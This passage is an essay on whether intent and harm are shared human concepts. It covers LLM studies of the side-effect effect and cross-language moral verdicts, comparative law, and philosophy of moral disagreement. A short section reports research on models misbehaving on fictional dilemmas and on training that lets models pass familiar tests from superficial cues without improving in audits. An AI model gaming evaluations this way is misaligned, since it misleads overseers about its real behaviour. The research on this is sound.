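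Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for the side-effect effect in small open models. They used 80 short scenarios, half with a bad side effect and half with a good one. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing but not caring that it will kill babies. Each model rated how intentional the side effect was from 0 to 10, answering each question 283 times. The researchers compared each model before and after fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

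| Model | Bad minus good, before fine-tuning | Bad minus good, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.06 | 1.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 1.60 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.51 | 3.83 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.39 | 6.07 |

In a study that used 20 of the same scenarios, 22 people showed a gap of 3.15. The largest Gemma model's gap was therefore larger than the human one, while the gaps for Llama and Mistral were smaller.

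Raimondi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning introduces the bias. But the models that had not been fine-tuned may just have been bad at the task. A model that has only learned to continue text may give middling numbers in answer to almost any question, which would make the gap small whatever the model had learned about intention.

The researchers then replaced the internal values at a single layer of each fine-tuned model with those from its earlier version. In the three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, this cut the gap to between 0 and 0.03. Average scores on four general tests fell by less than two percentage points, although Mistral lost almost ten points on a test of truthfulness. Reducing the gap is an improvement only if the effect is a bias rather than part of what people mean by "intentionally".

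*HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) uses Knobe's original stories to test how well AI agents can stand in for human participants. An agent succeeds if it reproduces the gap that Knobe found in a Manhattan park, so one that showed the reverse pattern, as the Samoan villagers did, would fail.

A model's judgments of who behaved well can also match people's even when it attributes different motives. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, compared five models with two human samples of 125 and 742 people. The models and the people judged a doctor who discovers fraudulent billing and either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. On average, the models rated the doctor's character in much the same order as people did. But people rated a doctor who spoke up as no keener to help others than one who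 stayed silent (a change of −0.01 on a six-point scale), and somewhat keener to harm a colleague (+0.66). All five models rated the doctor who spoke up as keener to help, by 0.65 to 3.52 points, and their ratings of the desire to harm showed no consistent change.

This is convergence on a ranking but not on the reasons for it. The difference matters for intent because a system that assumes good motives behind any act it rates highly could misjudge someone who does the right thing out of spite.

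Models' judgements of punishment can also shift for reasons unrelated to the case. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that the Chinese model Qwen3 judged acts more harshly when it rated them as more harmful, as people do. When the researchers steered it towards anger, it assigned harsher punishments to wrongdoers in tort and criminal stories. Anger also makes people more punitive, an effect that a judge would want to avoid.

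### The same dilemma in different languages

If a model had learned one human concept of harm, we might expect it to reach similar verdicts in every language. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 open models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish on four sets of moral questions. For one set, speakers of each language had supplied their own answers, so translation could not favour English. The models still matched English speakers best, scoring 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

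The reasoning varied less than the verdicts. Farid and colleagues had a second model classify the explanations of the best performer, Qwen3.5-27B. Weighing consequences was the most common approach in every language except Hindi, where appeals to duty were most common. They conclude that models apply shared abstractions and don't adopt each community's morality. That seems plausible, but the low Hindi score could also mean that the models understand Hindi less well.

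*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) separates the language of a moral dilemma from the language in which the model reasons about it. It uses 847 dilemmas from an English-language Reddit forum, where users ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese collection. In one dilemma, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English and sided with them in Chinese.

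Nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4, judged the stories with the text and the reasoning each in English or Chinese. Changing the language of reasoning shifted their verdicts by 7.2 percentage points on average, and changing the language of the story shifted them by 3.5. The difference therefore seems to lie more in how the models evaluated the stories than in how they interpreted them. However, the models were instructed to be "a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese", so some of the shift may have come from playing a role. Li and colleagues ran a separate experiment to check for this.

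Both effects were smaller than the gap between models and people. Reddit users blamed the person telling the story in 53.6 per cent of cases, while the 13 models in the wider comparison did so in 39.6 per cent. In the Chinese set, the figures were 50 and 29.7 per cent. The models were consistent across languages in that they were more lenient than people in both.

Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, asked whether languages reflect the institutions their speakers live with. Someone used to corrupt officials might see a bribe as a sensible way to get a permit. Six leading language models rated such acts from 1 to 5 in nine languages, from Danish to Bengali. In the first study, the stories stated the institutional problem explicitly, and the 48,128 ratings showed no sign of differing more between languages on these stories than on ordinary personal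 dilemmas.

The second study added stories that left the state of the institutions unclear. Languages diverged significantly more on these than on the personal dilemmas (p = 0.007), while the explicit stories again showed no significant difference (p = 0.142). Powdthavee suggests that plain words like "bribe" trigger the same trained response in every language. But the main test, which compared the ambiguous and explicit stories directly, missed significance (p = 0.086). The differences were also small, with a standard deviation between languages of about a third of a point even for the ambiguous story that divided them most. The divergence clearly followed real differences in corruption, the rule of law and press freedom only when Powdthavee left out Chinese.

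If the effect is real, it concerns how concepts are applied more than the concepts themselves. A model's answers in Hindi and Danish could reflect the same concept of harm, while the Hindi answers also reflect an assumption that dodging a tax does less damage where officials steal the money.

### A shared concept or English-language data

A model's answers may agree across languages because people everywhere share a concept, which the model learns from each language separately, or because the model learns mostly from English and applies the result to other languages. Research that Powdthavee cites favours the second explanation, at least for Chinese. Leading models, including Chinese ones, gave answers in Mandarin that were closer to Western opinion than to Chinese opinion, and telling them to take on a Chinese persona made little difference.

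Farid and colleagues traced more than 26,000 responses to training data and found that only about 3 per cent of the text matched it word for word. The related sources also differed considerably between languages. These findings rule out simple copying, but a model could still have learned its general concepts from English text and expressed them in local wording.

Cases on which human groups are known to differ would test the two explanations better than clear cases, because both explanations predict that a model will excuse self-defence in any language. Researchers could write new versions of the story about the chief and the environment and give the same Samoan text to Samoan speakers and a model. If the Samoan speakers reversed the side-effect effect and the model showed the American pattern, English would be the likely source of the model's answers. The stories would have to be new because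 a model may have read about the original experiment.

Researchers could also train separate models on Chinese, Arabic and Spanish text, with no English and as few translations as possible. If each model learned to distinguish accidents from deliberate harm in the same way, that would be much stronger evidence of a shared concept than one model's consistency across languages. This would be expensive, and impossible for languages with as little text as Samoan.

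### Recognising harm and avoiding it

A system that classifies harms correctly may still cause them, because it may not act on the principles it can state. *CORDA* (2026) gave models a ranking of moral principles to follow. When the ranking required the least total harm, models were usually willing to pull a lever to divert a trolley but tended to refuse to kill one person for his organs to save several others. *CORDA* treats this as a failure to follow instructions, caused by training that teaches models to avoid anything resembling direct harm. But most people would refuse too, so the models may have learned an ordinary moral distinction well.

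Training can sometimes close this gap. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., Anthropic, May 2026) describes training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas then fell to about zero, although giving advice is quite different from acting. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits. This may be because a model has to explain what matters when it gives advice, but can learn to pass a familiar test from superficial cues.

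That success may not be typical. In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Neither piece of work isolates intent or harm. A direct test would be to train a model to distinguish aims from side effects in stories about people, then check whether it takes more care over the side effects of its own actions.

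### How developers use the words

AI developers' published rules rely on the concepts of intent and harm but don't define them as a criminal code or a formula would. OpenAI's goal of preventing serious harm does not specify what counts as harm. Anthropic's constitution includes guidance on how Claude should weigh harms but no fixed baseline for measuring them. Claude would therefore have to decide whether a drug that saves 50 patients and kills 20 others is harmful or merely imperfect.

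The constitution is more specific about the state of mind that its absolute prohibitions require. They apply if Claude breaks them "knowingly and intentionally", or if it thinks it quite likely that it is breaking them. The first condition seems to require both foresight and purpose, so it would not cover the insurance bomber if "intentionally" meant what it does in the Model Penal Code. The second is a foresight test closer to recklessness than to English law's virtual certainty, though Anthropic doesn't specify how likely the violation has to seem.

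Lawmakers can also apply these words to developers. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that the European Union's AI Act treats an outcome as intended by the developer if it was foreseeable, and calls this circular. On that reading, a company whose social media app leaves its users isolated could be said to intend their isolation, even if nobody there wanted it or thought about it. English murder law had a similar rule until 1967.

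## Does the evidence support one target, several or none?

Developers who train an AI system on human judgements of intent and harm have to decide what it should reproduce. If people everywhere use the same two concepts, there may be a single target. The argument for one has three premises:

1. Separate traditions reached the same distinctions, such as the one between accidental and deliberate harm.
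2. The best explanation is a shared structure, either in people's minds or in the problems they face.
3. A system trained on enough human judgements will find that structure.

The argument against a single target also has three:

1. People in different societies give different verdicts on the same facts.
2. They would still do so if they all knew everything relevant.
3. A single target must return one verdict for each set of facts.

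The claims that a pattern is learnable, shared and correct are easy to confuse. A pattern is learnable if a system can work it out from examples and apply it to new cases, shared if different societies have it, and correct if it is the right way to judge. For example, a system could easily learn that Tang courts punished a master lightly for killing his slave. Eshnunna's lawmakers also put a lower price on a slave's life, so the idea that a slave's life was worth less was to some extent shared, but it was still wrong.

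### Galton's problem and borrowed law

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a survey of marriage and descent in about 350 societies. He thought the patterns he found revealed the stages through which societies develop. The statistician Francis Galton objected that some of these societies might have borrowed their customs from one another or inherited them from common ancestors. Tylor could then have counted one custom many times, a difficulty anthropologists call Galton's problem.

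It affects the first premise of the argument for convergence. Suppose forty countries define murder alike, but they copied the definition from four models, ten countries to each. A standard formula gives the number of independent cases they are worth:

number of countries ÷ (1 + (size of each family − 1) × *r*)

Here *r* is 0 if members of a family are no more alike than unrelated countries, and 1 if they are identical. With *r* = 1, the forty countries count as 40 ÷ 10 = 4 independent cases. With *r* = 0.5, they count as 40 ÷ 5.5, or about 7.

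Treating neighbouring or related societies as independent can produce false findings. Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, simulated traits that had no effect on each other in a world where neighbouring countries were very similar. Ordinary regressions found a relationship up to 77 per cent of the time, rather than the expected 5 per cent or so. When the researchers re-analysed twelve published correlations, allowing for distance and related languages, half were compatible with no relationship. The reported link between kinship and intent across ten societies is open to the same doubt, although those societies are scattered over several continents.

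The problem is worse for law, because governments copy laws on purpose. Graziadei (2006), in *Comparative Law as the Study of Transplants and Receptions*, and Dubber (2005), in *The Promise of German Criminal Law*, describe how far some models travelled:

| Model | Where it spread |
|---|---|
| Tang codes | Japan's imperial court, in the eighth century |
| French Civil Code of 1804 | Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and parts of Germany and Poland under Napoleon; later, often with changes, Italy, Romania, Haiti, Bolivia and others |
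| Indian Penal Code of 1860 | Ceylon, Burma, the Straits Settlements (roughly Malaysia and Singapore), and parts of East and West Africa |
| German criminal-law theory | Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Spain, Portugal, Greece, Turkey and Latin America |

The British politician Thomas Macaulay was the main designer of the Indian Penal Code, which he drafted in 1837 and India replaced only in 2024. *Thomas Macaulay, The Indian Penal Code (1837)* discusses how the code helped to entrench colonial rule. *The codification enterprise* also finds its influence in Canada, Australia and the American Model Penal Code. Agreement between criminal courts in Colombo and Singapore may therefore reflect British colonial rule more than human nature.

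Five of the six countries whose law would compensate a factory for losses from a cut power cable have civil codes that descend at least partly from the French code, so their agreement about harm is not fully independent. Greece, the sixth, drew on the German code, but German courts refuse such claims. The Greek result is therefore stronger evidence than the result from Belgium, one of the five.

Fan (1997), in *Die Rezeption der deutschen Strafrechtslehre und Strafvorschriften in der VR China*, explains that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan adopted German criminal law but that the People's Republic of China did not, partly because of Soviet influence. Yet the definitions of intention and negligence in Articles 14 and 15 of China's code match German law in substance. Fan takes the match as a sign of a historical connection with Germany and its East Asian followers, rather than as evidence that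 China arrived at *dolus eventualis* separately. Soviet influence probably carried German ideas as well, since Russian jurists had studied German theory before the revolution. Germany, Switzerland, South Africa and China may therefore all use a concept that was invented only once.

Agreement between legal systems can still be some evidence of a shared target when it results from borrowing. Most of the countries that received the French code from Napoleon kept it, or a modified version, after his defeat. A rule that offended everyone would have been easier to repeal. But a country can also keep an imported text and change what it means. Graziadei gives other reasons for the code's survival, including that many of its provisions were loose enough to fit local practice.

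### Evidence that borrowing does not explain

English and German criminal law are partly independent. Dubber notes that common-law countries developed their criminal law largely without German theory until fairly recently. The drafters of the Model Penal Code relied mainly on American and English law. But the two traditions share older roots. Frisch's *Reflections on the Influence of Philosophy on Criminal Law* traces Europe's criminal codes to the same natural-law and Enlightenment philosophy, and the phrase *mens rea* comes from a sermon by St Augustine about perjury.

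The classical Islamic rules are further removed, but not completely separate. In the Book of Numbers, a killer is a murderer if he struck with an iron tool or a deadly stone, and Muslim jurists later looked at the weapon in much the same way. The Qur'an refers explicitly to the Torah's rule of a life for a life.

The Tang code of China is the best evidence of separate development among the written codes. Tang jurists distinguished six kinds of killing: planned, intentional but unplanned, in a fight, of the wrong person, in a dangerous game, and by accident. Someone who killed by accident could pay copper instead of suffering the ordinary punishment. Tang lawmakers are very unlikely to have learned these distinctions from Roman or biblical law.

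Ethnographers have found the distinction between accidental and deliberate harm in many communities without written codes, including in Madagascar and among the Igbo. Missionaries and colonial courts had reached many of these places before the ethnographers did, so few of these cases are completely independent of outside influence. But people probably made this distinction before missionaries arrived.

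Finer distinctions are less consistent across cultures. In 2010 Linda Abarbanell and Marc Hauser reported that rural Maya in Mexico, like people in industrial countries, judged harm worse when someone used it as a means than when it was a side effect, but unlike them did not judge harmful actions worse than harmful omissions. The first premise of the argument for convergence is therefore fairly secure for accidental and deliberate harm, but much weaker for *dolus eventualis*, recklessness and the other categories that lawyers disagree about.

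Galton's problem affects evidence of disagreement too. *Contemporary Legal Transplants* (Spamann 2009) shows that countries have continued to copy corporate law mostly from within their own legal family since the colonial period. Differences between common-law and civil-law countries could therefore persist because each group copies a different source, and not because the two traditions are deeply incompatible. If fifty countries require near certainty for intention and fifty don't, the split might reflect only two original decisions that the other countries copied.

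Disagreement between closely related legal systems is more informative, because their shared origin should have made them alike. French judges built a wide system of strict liability on an article about damage caused by things in someone's custody, but Italian and Dutch judges, who inherited the same article, did not. The article's wording evidently allowed more than one view of who should pay.

### What a learner would find

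If separate societies did reach the distinction between accidental and deliberate harm on their own, they might have inherited the same mental capacities, or they might have solved the same problem. A neighbour who hurts someone deliberately is more likely to do it again than one who does so by accident, so the distinction is useful almost anywhere.

Barrett and Saxe point to evolutionary models in which groups sustain cooperation by responding only to visible actions and outcomes, so a community could survive without considering intentions at all. Yet every society studied closely seems to consider them at least sometimes, which is a reason to suspect shared psychology. However, the models are simple and may omit advantages that real people gain from inferring what others intend.

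A system may be able to learn from human judgements without identifying which explanation is right, since both predict a pattern in the data. But it will learn that pattern only if the examples vary intention independently of outcome. Language models already reproduce many human verdicts, sometimes while attributing different motives to the person judged than people do.

The third premise of the argument for convergence is therefore plausible where there are enough varied examples. It shows that a concept is learnable, but not which of two learnable concepts to choose when societies differ, or whether the concept most people share is correct.

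### Would disagreement survive full information?

Philosophers call a moral disagreement radical if it would persist even among people who knew the facts and reasoned well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) explains that some arguments against objective moral truth depend on radical disagreement. Scientists also disagree, but usually because they lack evidence.

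The philosopher John Mackie argued in 1977 that moral codes differ because people live differently. On his account, people mostly approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the reverse. He thought this explained the differences better than the view that every society perceives the same moral facts but many perceive them badly. His idea would imply that people who depend on their clan's protection come to think it right for the clan to pay for a homicide.

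Michael Smith, another philosopher, was more hopeful. In his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*, he argued that calling an act right in some circumstances roughly means that all fully rational people would want it done in those circumstances. On this view, if their desires would not converge, there are no moral facts of the kind we think we are discussing. Smith thought convergence was likely, partly because open argument has already changed minds about questions such as slavery.

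Cross-cultural evidence about the accidental poisoning doesn't settle which view is right. A Himba man and a woman in Los Angeles may disagree about how careful people should be around a well, or about whether the person in the story is telling the truth. Better information could resolve both disagreements. Any disagreement that remained would be about how much a mistake excuses when both accept it was innocent, and the published ratings don't isolate that.

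John Doris and Alexandra Plakias (2008) took a more carefully controlled example from research by the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett, who attributed some violence among white men in the American South to a culture of honour. In one experiment, employers received a letter from a job applicant who admitted killing a man in a fight. The victim had boasted about sleeping with the applicant's fiancée and challenged him to come outside. Southern and western employers answered more sympathetically than northern ones. When the applicant admitted stealing cars instead, replies hardly differed by region.

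All the employers read the same account of the killing, and it is hard to think of a fact that northerners knew and southerners didn't. Doris and Plakias cautiously concluded that the disagreement might well survive ideal conditions. But the philosopher David Brink counts a lack of systematic reflection as a defect in itself, and few employers reflect systematically before answering a letter. *What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?* rejects Cohen and Nisbett's theory that honour serves mainly to deter attackers. It argues that honour norms really are very different from liberal ones, but that their appeal suggests there are several sound moral outlooks rather than none.

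*The persistence of moral disagreement* points out that whether people would converge under ideal reflection largely depends on what counts as ideal. If a southerner who still sympathises with the killer counts as insufficiently reflective for that reason alone, convergence is guaranteed by definition. If reflection means only knowing the facts and avoiding contradictions, there is little reason to expect everyone to agree.

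In 1997 the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams doubted that fieldwork could establish radical disagreement. Her main example was Richard Brandt's 1940s study of the Hopi of Arizona. Hopi children tied birds to strings and played with them roughly. The birds often died, and adults didn't seem to mind. Brandt looked for a difference in belief that would explain this, such as a view that birds feel no pain, but didn't find one. He concluded that the Hopi and white Americans differed in a basic attitude to animal suffering.

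Moody-Adams replied that two people disagree in this way only if they are judging the same act and understand it the same way. She argued that an outsider can rarely be sure of this, because an act may have a religious or social meaning that no informant thinks to mention. She also objected to treating a few informants as the voice of a whole culture, since its own members criticise its customs. Dan Sperber made a similar complaint about the ten-society study.

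Her caution is justified, but taken to its limit it would make agreement as hard to establish as disagreement. If we can never be sure that the Hopi and a visitor are judging the same act, we can't cite the Hopi as evidence of convergence either.

The best evidence that fully informed people can still disagree comes from disputes within a single culture. The Californian judges who split four to two over Joy Turpin's claim shared the same facts, language and precedents, and they had months to think and could read each other's written arguments. Philosophers have debated pre-emption and the non-identity problem for decades without agreeing. They disagree mainly about harm. The evidence is weaker for radical disagreement about whether an honest mistake is an excuse, because most of it compares people who may also understand the situation differently.

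### Disagreeing or talking past each other

If the Himba man and the woman in Los Angeles mean different things by "bad", they may not be contradicting each other. Philosophers including John Rawls distinguish a concept from people's conceptions of it. Two villages can share the concept of an excuse, something that reduces a person's blame for what he did, but have different conceptions of it. One might accept any sincere mistake as an excuse, while the other accepts only a mistake that a careful neighbour could have made.

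People can even hold a concept that their own society's practice violates. Hannikainen, Tobia and colleagues, in *Are There Cross-Cultural Legal Principles?*, asked 3,054 people in eleven countries about eight principles of law, such as that laws must be public and must not punish acts that were legal at the time. Some participants judged whether actual laws obey the principles, and others whether laws could break them. The estimated chance of saying that actual laws obey a principle was 54 per cent, while the estimated chance of saying that laws could not break it was 81 per cent. Together these answers are illogical, since if actual laws break a principle, then laws can break it. But they suggest that people's idea of law doesn't come only from the laws around them.

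The difference appeared in every country, although it was small in India and Britain and large in Brazil and Poland. A similar study of excuses would be useful, because a society's strict-liability rule for homicide may be a poor guide to what its people consider an excuse.

The philosopher W. B. Gallie described in 1956 how people can share a concept while arguing about it permanently. An "essentially contested" concept, such as art or democracy, expresses a value and has several parts that people can rank differently. People who disagree about the concept still accept common examples and recognise that others use it differently. Harm fits this description fairly well, because everyone accepts a broken arm as a harm but people argue about whether to extend the word to insults, lost profits or a life that would not otherwise have existed. Intent fits less well, because someone can intend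 a good result as easily as a bad one, though the side-effect effect suggests that values influence how people apply the concept.

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons devised a thought experiment in the early 1990s to test whether a moral word means whatever regulates its use. They started from Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, where the liquid that people call "water" has a different chemical composition. A visitor from Earth who points at it and says "that isn't water" doesn't disagree with the locals, because they use the word for a different substance. On Moral Twin Earth, people use "right" and "wrong" to guide action as we do, but their use of these words depends on whether an act respects certain duties, whereas ours, we suppose, depends on its consequences.

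Horgan and Timmons thought we would regard the inhabitants of Moral Twin Earth as disagreeing with us about what is right. "Wrong" would then work differently from "water". Their argument relies on an intuition that some philosophers don't share. Dogramaci (2021) starts from theories about what gives words and thoughts their content. He argues that, on some of the most influential of these theories, moral disagreement can't support sceptical conclusions, and he criticises attempts by Gilbert Harman and Sharon Street to derive relativism from such disagreement.

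If the Himba man and the woman from Los Angeles sat on the same village council and had to decide whether the poisoner must leave, they couldn't both get their way. They would disagree about what to do, whatever each meant by "bad". But if they lived on different continents and each were describing what a man owes in their own community, they could both be right.

The answer also depends on which word is at issue. Americans and Samoans who give opposite answers about the chief and the environment may mean slightly different things by "intentionally" or its translation. If they agree on what he wanted and knew, they disagree about little except vocabulary. Disagreements about punishment are less likely to be only about vocabulary. Even a dispute over a word can matter, as the French campaign against the term "involuntary homicide" showed.

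### Four targets for the man at the well

The third premise of the argument against a single target is the easiest to reject. A single tax formula gives different bills to people with different incomes, and a single target could likewise take location as an input and return different verdicts on the same act in different places. This reply works for a target meant to predict or respect local judgements. It works for one meant to give the correct verdict everywhere only if the right way to judge an honest mistake depends on where it happens.

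Consider four targets, and what each would say about a man who poured insecticide into a well believing it was safe.

| Target | What it decides | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Common minimum | He harmed the villagers, and a deliberate poisoner would be at least as bad | What happened and what he believed |
| One function with local settings | More or less blame, depending on the village | The local standard of care and the weight of intent |
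| Distribution over verdicts | The share of people who would excuse him | Whose opinions count, and how much |
| Law of the place | Whether he is guilty of an offence or owes compensation | Which law applies and how courts read it |

**The common minimum** contains only the rules every society accepts. Nobody will find its verdicts outrageous, so in that sense it is the safest target, but it doesn't settle whether the man should be punished. It also shrinks as societies are added. If each society independently rejected a tenth of the candidate rules, ten societies would leave 35 per cent of them and fifty would leave about half of one per cent. Related societies reject many of the same rules, so the real minimum would shrink more slowly. Universal acceptance also doesn't make a rule correct, since a survey of ancient states might well have found that they all accepted slavery.

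**One function with local settings** is closest to Barrett and Saxe's view. They argue that people everywhere have the same mental ingredients and combine them according to who acted, what he did and why others are judging him. A toy version would be

blame = 10 × [(1 − *w*) × harm + *w* × fault]

where *w* is the weight of intent and the other quantities run from 0 to 1. Fault depends on what the man knew and on how much care the village expects. If the harm is 0.8, the function gives these scores:

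| Version of the story | Fault | Blame if *w* = 0.8 | Blame if *w* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| He meant to poison them | 1 | 9.6 | 8.4 |
| A careful man would have checked the label | 0.6 | 6.4 | 7.6 |
| Most people would have made the same mistake | 0.1 | 2.4 | 6.6 |
| He had the substance tested, and the tester lied | 0 | 1.6 | 6.4 |

Two villages can give the accidental poisoner similar scores for different reasons. One cares a lot about intent but expects great care near water, and gives him 6.4. The other gives him 6.6 because it cares little about intent, even though it thinks the mistake natural. In the story about the lying tester, he isn't at fault by any reasonable standard of care, so the first village's score drops to 1.6 while the second's only falls to 6.4. To learn how much weight a place gives intent and how much care it expects, a system would need that place's scores for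 many such variations.

The settings may not be constant within a society either. Barrett and Saxe report that American courts have ruled both ways on whether it is negligent to omit a precaution that few people take but that would have prevented an accident. Americans also disagree about whether good intentions excuse a remark that offends a minority, or whether everyone has a duty to learn what offends. And if every society needs its own setting for every kind of offence, the function can fit any set of verdicts, so it explains none of them. Mackie considered a similar proposal, that shared principles produce different rules in different circumstances, but thought that people often respond to an act directly, without applying a principle. A function that fitted perfectly could be learned and would in a sense be shared, but it would not show that any village had the right settings.

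**A distribution over verdicts** avoids choosing between them. A system might report that 90 per cent of people in one place would excuse the man and 20 per cent in another, but any combined figure would depend on how it weighted the two places. If the first has a million people and the second a thousand, pooling everyone gives 90 per cent, while counting each society equally gives 55 per cent. Neither figure describes the second place. Nor does a percentage settle whether the villagers should banish the man, which is a yes-or-no decision. A distribution is a good target for predicting how people will react but a poor one for deciding what to do, since a large majority can be wrong.

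Under **the law of the place**, someone with authority has already made the choice, which is an advantage. The Indian Penal Code excuses harm caused by accident during a lawful act done with proper care, and punishes rash or negligent handling of poison, so a court applying it would have to ask what the man should have checked. English law has no general crime of negligently injuring someone, but the Water Industry Act 1991 makes it an offence to pollute drinking water by an act or neglect. He might be guilty under that Act even if most English people would forgive him.

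But a place's law may not reflect its people's views. British officials imposed Macaulay's code on people who had no vote on it. Where village courts work alongside state courts, as among the Enga, there may be two laws to choose from. The law also does not always cover lies or broken promises that neighbours take very seriously. And a system that faithfully followed the law in Tang China would have sentenced a master who killed his slave to only a year.
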